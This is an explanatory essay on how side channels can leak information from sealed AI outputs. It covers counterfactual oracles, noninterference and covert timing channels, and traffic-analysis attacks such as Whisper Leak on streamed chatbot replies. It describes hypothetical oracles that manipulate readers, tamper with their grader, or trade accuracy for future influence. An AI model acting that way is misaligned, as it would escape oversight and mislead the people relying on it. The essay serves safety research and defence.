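# Side Channels That Leak Information from Unread AI Outputs

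## Side channels and what it means for an output to go unobserved

A side channel is an unintended path, such as running time or power use, through which a computation reveals information about the data it handles. Suppose someone asks an AI system whether a certain company will fail within three months, and a program locks the answer in a file that no person may open. A technician sees only that the machine ran for forty seconds. If the technician knows that a plain "no" usually takes about five seconds and that an account of a coming collapse takes thirty or more, the technician has a fair idea of the answer without opening the file.

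Some proposals for making AI safe depend on unread outputs not leaking information. In the best known, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a counterfactual oracle, an AI that can only answer questions and that earns reward only when no person sees its answer. In an erased episode, software hides the answer from people and scores it automatically. The safety argument requires that nothing outside the sealed scoring system depend on the content of an erased answer, a condition that can be called non-observation. This is a much stronger condition than nobody having opened the file, and computer scientists have studied the difference since the early 1970s.

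### The confinement problem

In the classic paper *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service program that someone else owns, on a shared computer. The service can harm the customer by doing its job badly, which leaves wrong outputs as evidence. It can also pass the customer's data to its owner, generally without leaving any sign. Lampson called preventing this second harm the confinement problem.

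His examples run from the crude to the odd, and he sorted them into three classes.

- **Storage.** The service writes the data into a file in its owner's directory, or into a temporary file that the owner reads before the system destroys it. File locks belong here too. If a system refuses to open a file that another program is using, the refusal is itself a yes-or-no signal, and two programs can pass a stream of bits this way without writing a word into any file.
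- **Legitimate channels.** The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the service can encode data in the bill. A strict format cuts this to "a few bits or tens of bits". Getting it to zero takes much more.
- **Covert channels.** The service varies how much it computes and how much it reads from disk, and another program notices the machine speeding up and slowing down. The signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code gets the message through reliably however small the effect on performance, so long as it is not zero. The data rate may be very low.

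To stop these leaks, the supervisor (the trusted core of the operating system) would have to block every such path, so somebody would first have to list them. Lampson wrote that "there is not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. His own list covered the possibilities he could think of, and power use was not among them. Thirty years later, *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) included power use along with other channels, such as whether a program finishes and whether it exhausts a shared disk.

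Lampson considered total isolation, under which a confined program may call no other program, but judged it quite impractical because even the supervisor's routine memory management can carry a signal. He preferred a rule he called masking, under which the customer specifies the bill and the system load in advance and the supervisor makes the program conform, if necessary by slowing it down or generating pointless disk traffic. An oracle machine that always ran for the same length of time would be masked. Masking can use a lot of time and computing resources. A customer who can tolerate some leakage can use fewer by limiting how much information the remaining channels can carry.

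### Side channels and covert channels

Lampson used "covert" for any channel not built for communication. Later writers usually split that class by what the sender intends. *Survey of Microarchitectural Side and Covert Channels, Attacks, and Defenses* (Szefer, 2018) uses "covert channel" for one in which a sender manipulates the state of the machine so that a receiver can read messages from it. In a side channel, nobody means to send anything, and the leak is a by-product of how the system works. *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives pizza orders at the Pentagon as an example. A burst of late-night deliveries suggests that something unusual is happening, although the people ordering don't intend to signal it.

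The physical path can be the same in both cases. Szefer traces most of the paths inside a processor to two design choices, which are sharing hardware between programs and letting some operations run faster than others. Data in the nearest cache (a small, fast memory beside the processor) arrives in one or two clock cycles, while data from main memory can take hundreds. Removing the difference would mean making every operation as slow as the slowest. These leaks therefore result largely from designing for speed, and we should expect them even in well-built machines.

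A side channel can carry more information when the sender is trying to communicate. Someone who only times a machine must rely on whatever correlation exists between the secret and the running time, which may be weak. A willing sender can choose which facts to transmit, repeat them, and add error correction of the kind Lampson had in mind.

Armstrong and O'Rourke argue that most oracles would have a reason to influence people through the content of their answers, since influence could win them more control. An oracle with that motive that could not use its normal channel would still have some control over how long its answer is, and therefore over how long the machine runs. Running time would then be a covert channel rather than a side channel, even though the hardware had not changed.

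There are two reasons not to overstate the risk of a covert channel. The owner of Lampson's service knew the code and was waiting for the message, but an oracle may have nobody outside who is trying to decode anything. A covert channel also requires a motive, unlike an ordinary side channel, and Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle's reward to remove it. The covert case therefore arises only if the design fails or if training has left the system with some other goal.

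### Noninterference

Most computer security in daily use is access control, a list of who may open which file. It stops direct reading, but Sabelfeld and Myers write that access checks restrict the release of information "but not its propagation". In an erased episode, the scoring program must have permission to open the answer. Once the program has the text, the permission system does not control what it does next. The program might copy a phrase into an error message or take longer to score a longer answer. Access control would be enough if only leak-free programs received permission, but the permission system cannot identify them.

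The stronger property is noninterference. The usual reference is a 1982 paper by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, *Security Policies and Security Models*, the subject of Purdue's *Noninterference*, a course lecture. SRI, the research institute whose computer science laboratory developed the theory, explains it in terms of separate domains within a system: one domain does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees. For a sealed answer, this comes to saying that changing the answer changes nothing an outside observer can see. As a formula, adapted from the one Sabelfeld and Myers give for programs:

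For all answers a and b, and every public input p: View(a, p) = View(b, p)

Here p is everything not secret, such as the question and the time of day, and View is everything the observer can perceive when the machine runs. If the two views are equal for every pair of answers, the observer cannot tell the answers apart.

The words "for all" matter most, because a single run can leak information without any sign of it in the record. Suppose a program switches on a lamp if the sealed answer is "yes" and does nothing if it is "no". On a "no" run, the program copies nothing and changes nothing public, so even a complete record of that run would show no leak. Yet anyone who knows the program and sees that the lamp is off can infer the answer. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude more generally that confidentiality is a property of the set of all possible runs and cannot be determined from any single one.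 An audit showing that nobody opened the file on a particular day is therefore weak evidence that the output went unobserved.

"View" is the other difficult term. A program can satisfy the formula on an abstract computer that consumes no power but violate it on a real one whose power use an observer can measure. A proof of noninterference holds only for a given list of what observers can perceive, and such a list is hard to make, as Lampson found.

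Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different text each time. The definition therefore has to compare probabilities, and each possible view must have the same probability whatever the secret is. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, proved a property of this kind for a small programming language in which AI agents can hold conversations, write code and run it, and a computer checked the proofs. Their theorem deliberately allows one leak, which is that the secret may affect whether a run finishes, but it limits the size of that leak. The probabilities of what an observer sees can differ between two secrets by at most the average of the two chances of not finishing. If a run fails to finish 2% of the time under either secret, the difference is at most 2 percentage points.

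This is mostly harmless for one run, but repeated runs can leak much more. Garby and colleagues also describe a weakness in CaMeL, an existing defence for AI agents, in which an ordinary retry loop sits outside the part of the system that tracks secrets. Each attempt reveals whether the security policy blocked it, which is one bit of information. Because the loop can run any number of times, these bits can add up to the whole secret.

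Noninterference is often considered too strict to use. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control (2025)* rejects it for agents because it would essentially forbid an agent to do anything publicly visible after reading anything secret. The paper instead uses a weaker property that covers only direct copying, and its model excludes timing and the length of network packets. The objection to noninterference is a good one for an agent that has to read private email and then book a flight. It is weaker for an oracle in an erased episode, which doesn't need to do anything publicly visible after writing its answer.

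### Counting a leak in bits

Leak capacity measures how far a system falls short of noninterference. It is the largest number of bits an observer could learn through a channel, per run or per second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities.

The simplest bound on leakage comes from counting the values an observer can distinguish. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, prove that an observation with N possible values leaks at most log2(N) bits, regardless of what the observer wants to know or how clever the observer is. One look at a lamp that is either on or off leaks at most 1 bit. If a stopwatch can distinguish 20 running times, timing one run leaks at most log2(20), or about 4.3 bits.

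A leak of L bits multiplies the chance of guessing a secret correctly by at most 2 to the power L. With 20 possible running times the factor is 20, so an observer who had one chance in a million of guessing the sealed answer now has at most one in 50,000. Noise reduces the leak. If an observer misreads a yes-or-no signal 10% of the time, whether it is a yes or a no, the formula of Issa and colleagues gives log2(1.8), or about 0.85 bits. At a 50% error rate, the leak is zero.

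Two timings of 20 values each make 400 possible pairs, so the bounds add. Two runs can leak at most 8.6 bits, and a thousand can leak at most about 4,300, enough for about 540 characters of plain text. The number of runs an observer needs depends on the secret. Rakotonirina and Köpf note in *On Aggregation of Information in Timing Attacks* that a single measurement may reveal a one-bit secret, while a long one such as a cryptographic key usually takes many measurements combined. This is a problem for oracles because the most consequential answers are often short, such as the one-bit answer to "Will the treatment work?"

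Average measures of leakage can mislead, as shown by an example that Issa and colleagues borrow from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith. With an 80-bit secret, one channel reveals the entire secret one time in eight and otherwise almost nothing, while another always reveals exactly the first 11 bits. Mutual information, the standard average measure, is slightly lower for the first channel, at about 10.2 bits against 11, even though only that channel gives an observer a realistic chance of learning the whole secret. The worst-case measure of Issa and colleagues gives 77 bits for the first channel and 11 for the second, which is surely the better description. The choice of measure matters in practice because small leaks are unavoidable in practical systems, according to Smith (2011) in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*.

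Leak capacity should be considered together with leak probability, the chance that the content of an erased answer influences someone or something outside the sealed system. A forgotten backup of the full text has an enormous capacity but perhaps a tiny probability of influencing anything outside the system, whereas a running time shown on a public status page leaks a few bits at most but does so every time.

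### Where an answer exists, and who is near it

An answer passes through several stages from when a model starts writing it until the last copy disappears, and different people and programs can reach it at each stage.

| Stage | Where the answer is | Possible observers |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | In the processor, while the model writes | Other programs on the same chip; anyone who can time the run or meter its power |
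| Memory | In main memory, caches and temporary files | The operating system, administrators, the next program to use the same memory |
| Transmission | On its way to storage or to the scoring system | Anyone who can see the size and timing of the traffic, even if encryption hides the text |
| Logging | In error reports, backups, usage records and bills | Engineers, billing staff, auditors, courts |
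| Scoring | In the sealed system, beside the real outcome | The people who maintain the scoring code; any program that receives the reward |
| Deletion | In surviving copies, or in storage that nothing has yet overwritten | The next user of the disk or memory; repair technicians |

Scoring determines how long all the other precautions have to last, which is easy to overlook. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, an internal system records the hidden answer and keeps it until the true answer is known. One of their examples is a company's stock price in three months' time. The system's answer to that question has to be stored for three months, through any backups, software updates and staff changes.

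The reward is an output too. Issa and colleagues prove that processing cannot increase a leak, so if a reward with 20 possible levels were the only thing to leave the sealed system, no later observer could learn more than 4.3 bits from each erased answer. But when an oracle learns from erased episodes, training adjusts the model according to both what it answered and how wrong it was, and people later read what the adjusted model writes. A learning oracle therefore does not meet Lampson's first requirement for a confined program, that it keep no memory from one call to the next. Strict noninterference is then impossible even on perfect hardware, unless the operators stop the learning or discard what the oracle learned before anyone reads its next answer.

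## The counterfactual oracle: an AI scored only on answers nobody reads

An oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts can raise its score by predicting better or by making forecasts that help bring about what they predict. If a trusted oracle predicts that a stock will rise, investors may bid up the price and make the prediction true. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle so that it can raise its score only by predicting better.

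They assumed the worst about the system. In their model the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead people to release it, and release would bring the highest possible reward. An oracle that always shut down before anyone read its answer would have nothing to gain from such an output, but it would have no reason to give helpful answers either. The counterfactual oracle gets that reason from a small share of episodes in which nobody reads the answer at all. (A second design in the same paper limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers.)

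### How an episode runs

1. A person asks about a quantity F that someone can measure later, such as a company's stock price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. Erasure, the event E, has a small probability.
4. If E does not happen, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down. Only then do people read the answer.
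5. If E happens, people never see the answer. An automatic system stores it, follows F through a source chosen in advance, records the final value and pays the oracle a score, S(F, o). Then the episode ends.

The whole reward fits in one line:

R = I_E · S(F, o)

I_E equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. If people read the answer, the reward is zero whatever they do afterwards, so the oracle would get no reward even if it persuaded them to release it.

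The scoring system has to store each erased answer and keep it sealed until the correct answer is known, so these answers accumulate. An organisation that asked 100 three-month questions a day and erased 1% of the answers would have about 90 in storage at any time.

The question doesn't have to be secret, and often it can't be. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that "Will this medical treatment work?" gets useful answers only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. The people who run the trial must know what they are testing, but nothing about the oracle's answer may reach them. No one may ask another oracle the erased question and read its answer either, because the first oracle could anticipate this.

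### Why the best answer is the unread one

S is a proper scoring rule, which means the answer with the highest average score is the true expectation of F. The usual example is the negative squared error, −(F − o)², where o is the answer. Suppose F is equally likely to be 0 or 20. An answer of 10, the true expectation, has an average squared error of 100, compared with 104 for an answer of 12 and 200 for an answer of 20.

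Armstrong and O'Rourke use a general recipe for such rules. Take a smooth, strictly convex function g (one that curves upward everywhere) and set

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o)

If the expectation of F is m, the average score of the answer o is g(o) + (m − o) · g′(o). On a graph, this is the height at m of the tangent to the curve g at o. A convex curve lies above its tangent lines, so the height is greatest when the tangent touches the curve at m, and the best answer is therefore m. With g(o) = o², the score is 2Fo − o². This is the negative squared error plus F², a term that does not change which answer scores best as long as the oracle cannot affect F.

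Because of I_E, only erased episodes count towards the reward. The average reward is the probability of E times the average score in erased episodes. The probability multiplies the score of every answer alike, so it doesn't change which answer is best. That answer is E(F|E), the expectation of F given that nobody reads the answer, on one condition:

E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every answer o

This equation states the non-observation assumption for F, the quantity the question asks about. In erased episodes, the average value of F must not depend on the oracle's answer. If it does, the oracle can improve its score by choosing an answer that changes F, and the safety argument no longer applies.

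There is a small gap here. Equal averages are enough for the 2Fo − o² version of the score. Under plain squared error, an oracle could also gain from an answer that left the average of F alone and made F less variable, since a steadier quantity is easier to predict. A stricter condition closes the gap. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, replaced the reward with a plain sequence predictor, which forecasts the next observation from a history of earlier ones and receives a special message, e, when an erasure occurs. If no information leaks, then, in slightly simplified notation,

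P(y | h, e, x) = P(y | h, e, x′)

for every history h, every next observation y and every pair of predictions x and x′. Here the entire distribution has to stay the same, including its spread.

Both conditions can hold despite some leaks. Suppose everybody learns that an erasure has taken place, and the oracle's silence makes investors nervous. This may well change F, but by the same amount for every possible answer, so E(F|E) takes a different value and the equation still holds. The same is true if the machine always runs for forty seconds. The equation fails when something that varies with the content of the answer reaches someone who can affect F. For example, it would fail if the running time grew with the predicted price and a trader could see how long the machine ran.

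Once forecasts influence outcomes, a proper scoring rule may no longer reward honesty. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives examples using the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. In one, a self-defeating prophecy, the forecast affects which decision people make, and misreporting can score better than the correct forecast. Making people choose at random some of the time does not fully fix the incentive.

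### The 26-company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small simulation of 26 fictional companies. When nobody sees the oracle's prediction, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so the first company makes 25 and the last makes nothing. When people do see the prediction, it partly confirms itself, and the profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicted. For example, if a company would have made 6 and people see the oracle predict 6, it makes 7.8.

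The oracle is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It receives the identity of a company, predicts its profit and learns only from erased episodes. Its squared error in those episodes falls to zero. In read episodes the error stays well above zero, because the network predicts p, the profit the company would make if nobody read the prediction, and the company then makes 1.3p. The profit formula implies that a fully trained oracle would have a mean squared error of about 19 in read episodes if people asked about every company equally often.

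The simulation does little more than confirm the algebra. Its network has no model of investors and cannot plan, and the programmers wrote the erasure to be perfect.

The error in read episodes also illustrates an objection to the design's usefulness. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that anyone who asks an oracle a question intends to read the answer, so an answer that assumes nobody will read it describes the wrong world. If someone reads the forecast of 10, the profit will be 13. The alternative is to ask for an answer that remains true after publication, which in this example is 17.5. Heitzig shows that this is risky because more than one answer can make itself true. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each become correct if announced. The rule the oracle uses to pick one of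 the three would therefore influence the startup's chances. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities, selected by a rule fixed in advance.

The objection is more serious for some questions than for others. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them. A warning should therefore describe what happens if nobody reads it, but a profit forecast made the same way would be off by 30% once published.

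### What a partial leak does

Armstrong and O'Rourke did not simulate a leak. The calculations below are an added illustration that borrows their profit formula.

Suppose that a fraction λ of erased answers reaches investors, who react exactly as they would to a published forecast. λ is then the leak probability. If the unread profit is p and the oracle answers x, the average profit in erased episodes is

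(1 − λ)p + λ(0.7p + 0.6x) = p(1 − 0.3λ) + 0.6λx

What the oracle ends up answering depends on how it arrives at its answers. Ordinary regression adjusts each answer towards the recorded outcomes and treats those outcomes as given. It stops moving when the answer equals the average profit that follows from it:

x = p(1 − 0.3λ) / (1 − 0.6λ)

With p = 10 and λ = 0.1, this is 10.32. An oracle that counts its own influence would instead minimise its expected squared error, knowing that x affects the profit:

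(1 − λ)(x − p)² + λ(0.4x − 0.7p)²

The minimum is at

x = p(1 − 0.72λ) / (1 − 0.84λ)

which is 10.13 for the same numbers. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) supplies names for the two solutions. The regression answer is a fixed point, a prediction that equals what one should believe given that one has made it. The answer with the highest expected score is performatively optimal.

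| Leak probability λ | Ordinary regression | Oracle that counts its own influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.01 | 10.03 | 10.01 |
| 0.1 | 10.32 | 10.13 |
| 0.5 | 12.14 | 11.03 |
| 1 | 17.50 | 17.50 |

The oracle that takes its influence into account moves its answer less than regression does. When an answer leaks, raising it by 1 also raises the profit by 0.6, so the gap between them shrinks by only 0.4. When it doesn't leak, the same increase moves the answer a full 1 further from the truth. At λ = 0.1, the expected squared error is 0.884 for this oracle's answer of 10.13, 0.900 for the leak-free answer of 10, and 0.917 for the regression answer. Regression therefore moves upward from 10 even though this makes its score slightly worse. At λ = 1, both methods answer 17.5, which produces a profit of exactly 17.5 and so has no error.

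The distortion here shrinks roughly in proportion to λ, and a 1% leak shifts the answer by at most 0.3%. Small leaks also mostly remove Heitzig's problem of several self-confirming answers. At a leak probability of 10%, two different answers can both confirm themselves only if the investors' reaction moves profits by an average of 10 for every 1 added to the forecast between those answers. Most reactions to a forecast are weaker than that, although panics such as bank runs can be that abrupt.

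The danger is greater when some quite different answer would manipulate whoever saw it. Suppose that this answer scores c less than the honest one when it stays sealed and g more when it leaks. On average it gains λg and loses (1 − λ)c, so it pays when

λ > c / (c + g)

If scores run from 0 to 1 and honest answers average 0.9, manipulation can raise the average by at most 0.1. With g = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the break-even leak probability is about 9%, and with c = 0.001 it is 1%. The best-scoring behaviour switches abruptly from honesty to manipulation when the leak probability passes this threshold.

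An engineer can try to reduce the leak probability λ, but the tolerable level depends on c, the accuracy lost by giving a manipulative answer, which nobody can easily measure. If the score depends only on a single number in a long written answer, changing the rest of the text doesn't lower the score, so c is zero and any chance of a leak is enough to favor manipulation. Hard questions are worse than easy ones because a low honest score leaves more room for g. For an oracle that plans, the relevant λ is the leak probability in its own model of the world, which may be higher or lower than the real one.

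### Erasure as supervised learning

Much of the later discussion has dropped the language of rewards and escapes. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design as ordinary machine learning. In supervised learning, a program compares a model's output with a label (the correct answer) and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. Dai's version keeps training the oracle for as long as it is in use, selects the training episodes at random, and requires that the oracle's output not affect the labels. Selecting an episode for training is equivalent to an "erasure".

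In most supervised learning, the labels are independent of the model's answers. When a model learns to recognise animals from old photographs, for example, people labelled the photographs before the model produced anything. A forecasting oracle answers first and gets its label months later, so its answer could affect the label in the meantime. Isolating the stored answer restores the label's independence.

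Dai credits the idea behind the random selection to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposes choosing the training cases only after the learner has acted. If the learner cannot predict the choice, it cannot tell the cases it trains on from the cases people use, so good behaviour in training should carry over. He expects this to be overkill in most applications, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator for it. A predictable draw would be a more serious flaw with a very capable oracle. If the oracle could tell in advance which answers people would read, it could behave well in erased episodes and have no training on how to behave in the episodes where people read its answers.

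### Turner's objection: the grader is a machine too

In the discussion below Dai's post, the AI researcher Alex Turner objected to the assumption that an automatic grader is safe from the oracle. A physical system computes the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), and the oracle's predictions can affect that system. Turner argued that merely making the grader very hard to hack has the same weakness as keeping a dangerous AI in a box, because the operators would still be running a system that searches for ways to hurt them.

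Dai replied that the grader could hold the oracle's output in a memory buffer with minimal processing, then compare it with the independently produced label using a simple distance metric. Dai acknowledged that an oracle might still hack this process and give itself a loss of zero, but thought the risk was much smaller than with reinforcement learning or with labels that people produce after seeing the output.

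This is a good engineering answer. Subtracting one fixed-length number from another leaves very little for an output to exploit, and a program can do it in the same number of steps whatever the numbers are, which also helps against timing leaks. A grader that reads essays would have neither advantage. But the simple distance measure protects only the final scoring step. The buffer still has to hold the answer for months, and the value of F still comes from an outside source that an answer could affect if it leaked.

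Another participant in the discussion replied to Turner that gradient descent, the standard training method, would not optimise for hacking the grader. Gradient descent changes a model's weights, its internal numbers, in small steps that reduce the loss. Dai reasoned that training could produce either a model that minimises the real distance between its output and the label, or one that minimises whatever number the grader computes. The two behave identically in every episode where no hacking occurs, so nobody can tell them apart from training results alone. Dai then saw that even the first model could minimise the distance by changing the label. The designers need a model that acts as if it had no influence on the label even when it has some, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent". Dai added a note to the original post recording this change of mind.

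A weaker form of Turner's objection therefore still holds. Nobody in the exchange showed that a model would attack a simple grader. But the break-even rule applies to tampering with the grader just as it applies to influencing investors, and we can't learn the values of c and g for a powerful network by simulating a tiny one.

### Imagining the erasure instead

Some later proposals avoid the sealed store by never erasing anything. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the erasure events happen only inside the world model the oracle uses for planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly suggests asking an AI how likely an event is, assuming the AI's output has no influence on reality, for instance because somebody deletes it immediately.

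An imagined erasure leaves no hidden file for a technician to find, but it also produces no true value against which to check the hidden answer. The 2025 paper acknowledges part of this problem, noting that any probability might appear valid if the imagined situation contradicts the AI's training data. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, add that when nobody can verify the imagined outcomes, training may favour versions of the imagined world that are easier to predict but less accurate. Real erasures require more resources, but they allow the AI's answers to be corrected against what actually happened.

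### From an unread answer to later answers

Even with perfect seals, information about a learning oracle's erased answers leaks into later answers that people read, because the score from each erased episode changes the oracle's weights.

A toy case shows how a later answer can reveal an erased one. Suppose an oracle keeps a single estimate, and each training step moves it one-fifth of the way towards the truth. If the truth is 10, an erased answer of 8 leads to a next answer of 8.4, and an erased answer of 12 leads to 11.6. Anyone who reads 8.4 and knows both the truth and the rule can work out that the erased answer was 8. In a large network trained on many episodes, the traces of any one answer would blend with others and be much harder to recover, but later outputs would still depend on that answer.

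The update happens only after F is known, so it cannot affect F for that question. The equation E(F|E, o) = E(F|E) can therefore still hold for the episode in which the answer was written. But the update can affect other episodes, including any with erased answers whose questions have yet to resolve. An oracle could exploit this path only by giving up some accuracy now to make later questions easier. Researchers call a system non-myopic if it makes such trades and myopic if it considers only the current episode. They disagree about whether training would ever produce a non-myopic oracle.

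In the discussion of Dai's post, a commenter named Ofer described a learning rule that looks only at the current episode. After each episode, the rule keeps the model unchanged if it succeeded and scrambles its weights at random if it failed. Yet over a very long run, the models that survive are those whose behaviour also leads to success in future episodes, by whatever means.

Dai pointed out that gradient descent works differently because it computes the direction of each step from the loss in a single episode, so it should move away from weights that raise the current loss to lower a later one. Ofer agreed that the argument did not apply to gradient descent, though it might still apply to evolutionary methods. Another participant wrote that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, to the best performance within each episode. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger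 was less reassured because he thought non-myopic models might be easier for training to find, especially where the boundary between episodes is messy, as it is for any system whose actions in one episode can affect the next.

There is experimental evidence on both sides. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests a learner that predicts two random quantities, both zero on average, so the correct prediction for each is zero. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, it is penalized immediately, but the other quantity becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. This reproduces the reduced-variability loophole in squared error. Learners trained by plain gradient descent almost never exploited it.

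The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The loss function stayed the same, but the learners now often gave less accurate predictions that made later ones easier, particularly in large populations with frequent replacement. Selection acts on the scores learners achieve, including any gains from their own influence. In the leak example above, gradient descent would settle at 10.32, but an outer loop that kept the copies with the lowest error would favour 10.13.

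A learner can also fail without an outer loop. In another test, Krueger and colleagues had a learner play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so that cooperating lowered its immediate reward but raised its reward on the next turn. They used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action, and set it to ignore all future rewards. In three of five runs, the learner still cooperated 80–90% of the time. A learner that has been cooperating tends to be in the good situation its last move created, and it wrongly attributes the resulting reward to its current move. Reassurance about gradient descent in supervised learning therefore doesn't apply to every way of building an oracle, and the original design uses a reward.

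A remedy called context swapping rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier moves. This brought the bad behaviour down to nearly normal levels in the simple tests, though with ten learners and replacement at every step, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender. An oracle that forecasts the real economy could not use it because there is only one economy to rotate through.

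Rubi and Johannes think that myopia is the more likely outcome of the usual training, but they say that no gradient pushes towards it and that no current method can guarantee it. This is compatible with Dai's argument because they mainly consider a different case, an oracle trained on historical data, in which its answers never affected anything. Myopic and non-myopic models score the same on that data, so training has nothing to correct. Dai's argument applies when the sacrifice shows up in the current loss. In terms of the break-even rule, gradient descent pushes against manipulation only to the extent that c is greater than zero.

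Information can also leak without a weight update. A model's answers to different questions are logically connected, so an answer that people read may reveal something about a related answer that is still sealed. If people act on the answer they read, the hidden prediction has in effect influenced the world that produces the training signal.

The most developed recent response gives up learning from live episodes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor on a fixed dataset with a "consequence-invariant" procedure. The training objective, the rule for updating the weights and the rule for choosing among saved versions of the model must not use any signal that depends on the consequences of releasing the predictor's answers. This explicitly rules out choosing the version that proved most accurate after release,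 which would be an outer loop of the kind that Krueger and colleagues tested. The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, treating each answer as an outside intervention, but no learning signal may flow back through the released answer. If people later observe those effects, they can use the observations only by adding them to the dataset for a new training run.

That rule removes the reward for influence, but information can still flow from old answers to the next predictor, because those answers can shape the world that supplies its data. For safety, Bengio and colleagues rely on a bound. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the share of dangerous ones among equally accurate predictors before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could have increased that share. They argue that both numbers are small for harms that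 would take many coordinated errors, but their argument is about plausible training methods and they have not proved it.

The drawback is that the predictor adapts more slowly, since it cannot learn from new outcomes until somebody trains a successor. The ban would also be hard for a company to keep, because businesses normally drop a predictor whose published forecasts have gone badly, and doing so selects predictors by their consequences.

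## Whisper Leak: what encrypted traffic reveals about an answer

A sealed answer may have to travel from the machine that wrote it to a storage system or a grader. Encryption hides the words but not the amount or timing of the data sent. Researchers have measured this leak most thoroughly on ordinary chatbots.

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Most chatbots stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the standard encryption protocol for web traffic, encrypts each message separately. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains that the encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant. If the constant is 100 bytes, "Yes" travels as 103 bytes and "Unfortunately" as 113. Anyone on the route can see the size of each packet and the time between packets. TLS does not hide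 length, so this is not a fault in the protocol.

### Word lengths, pauses and total length

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn et al., 2024) showed that packet sizes revealed the length of each token in replies from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and many other assistants. Even when the lengths are known, many texts can fit them. For example, "She has a ____ and a ____" can be completed in nearly 800,000 ways with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. The researchers therefore trained a language model on sample replies from the chatbot under study to guess the most likely text.

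In a test on 10,000 GPT-4 replies, the attack inferred the topic of the opening segment, roughly a sentence, 54.5% of the time and reconstructed its text very accurately 28.9% of the time. For whole replies, the figures were 38% and 5.5%. Openings are easier because chatbots start with stock phrases. When the attack was trained on general web text instead of the chatbot's own replies, its success rate on openings fell to 5%.

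Pauses leak information too. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) studies speculative decoding and similar ways of speeding up a model. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Tokens arrive in a burst when the large model accepts the draft and more slowly when it rejects it, so predictable text comes faster. The April 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on easy requests as on hard ones.

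Carlini and Nasr used the timing and sizes of ChatGPT's packets to tell medical questions from programming questions, and were right about 80% of the time after a single message. They identified which of ten languages a reply was in about half the time, compared with one time in ten for random guessing. They did not recover the text of replies. One classifier trained on GPT-3.5 did no better than random guessing after about a month, apparently because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

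*Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) shows that total response time can leak information about an answer even without streaming. A model takes roughly the same time over each token, so the total time reveals approximately how many tokens it wrote. When people ask a model to classify a text and explain its choice, the explanations tend to be longer for some verdicts than for others. The researchers timed GPT-4o over the internet and inferred the verdict with a success rate of 74.7%. On three translation models, timing identified the output language with an average precision of 76–83%. The observer had to know what task the user had set.

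### The Whisper Leak experiment

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether an observer could tell when someone was asking a chatbot about a particular topic. The observer only monitors the network traffic, and could be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi.

"Whisper Leak" tested 28 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The only target topic was the legality of money laundering. The researchers wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help and sent each version 100 times. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They set aside 20 of the 100 versions to test the classifiers on wordings that were not in the training data. They also added stray spaces to make every query unique, because providers' caches can speed up answers to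 repeated text.

Whisper Leak trained three kinds of classifier on the traffic. LightGBM combines many small decision trees, and an LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step. DistilBERT is a small language model, retrained here to read packet sizes and the time gaps between packets as if they were words. Each classifier used sizes alone, gaps alone, or both.

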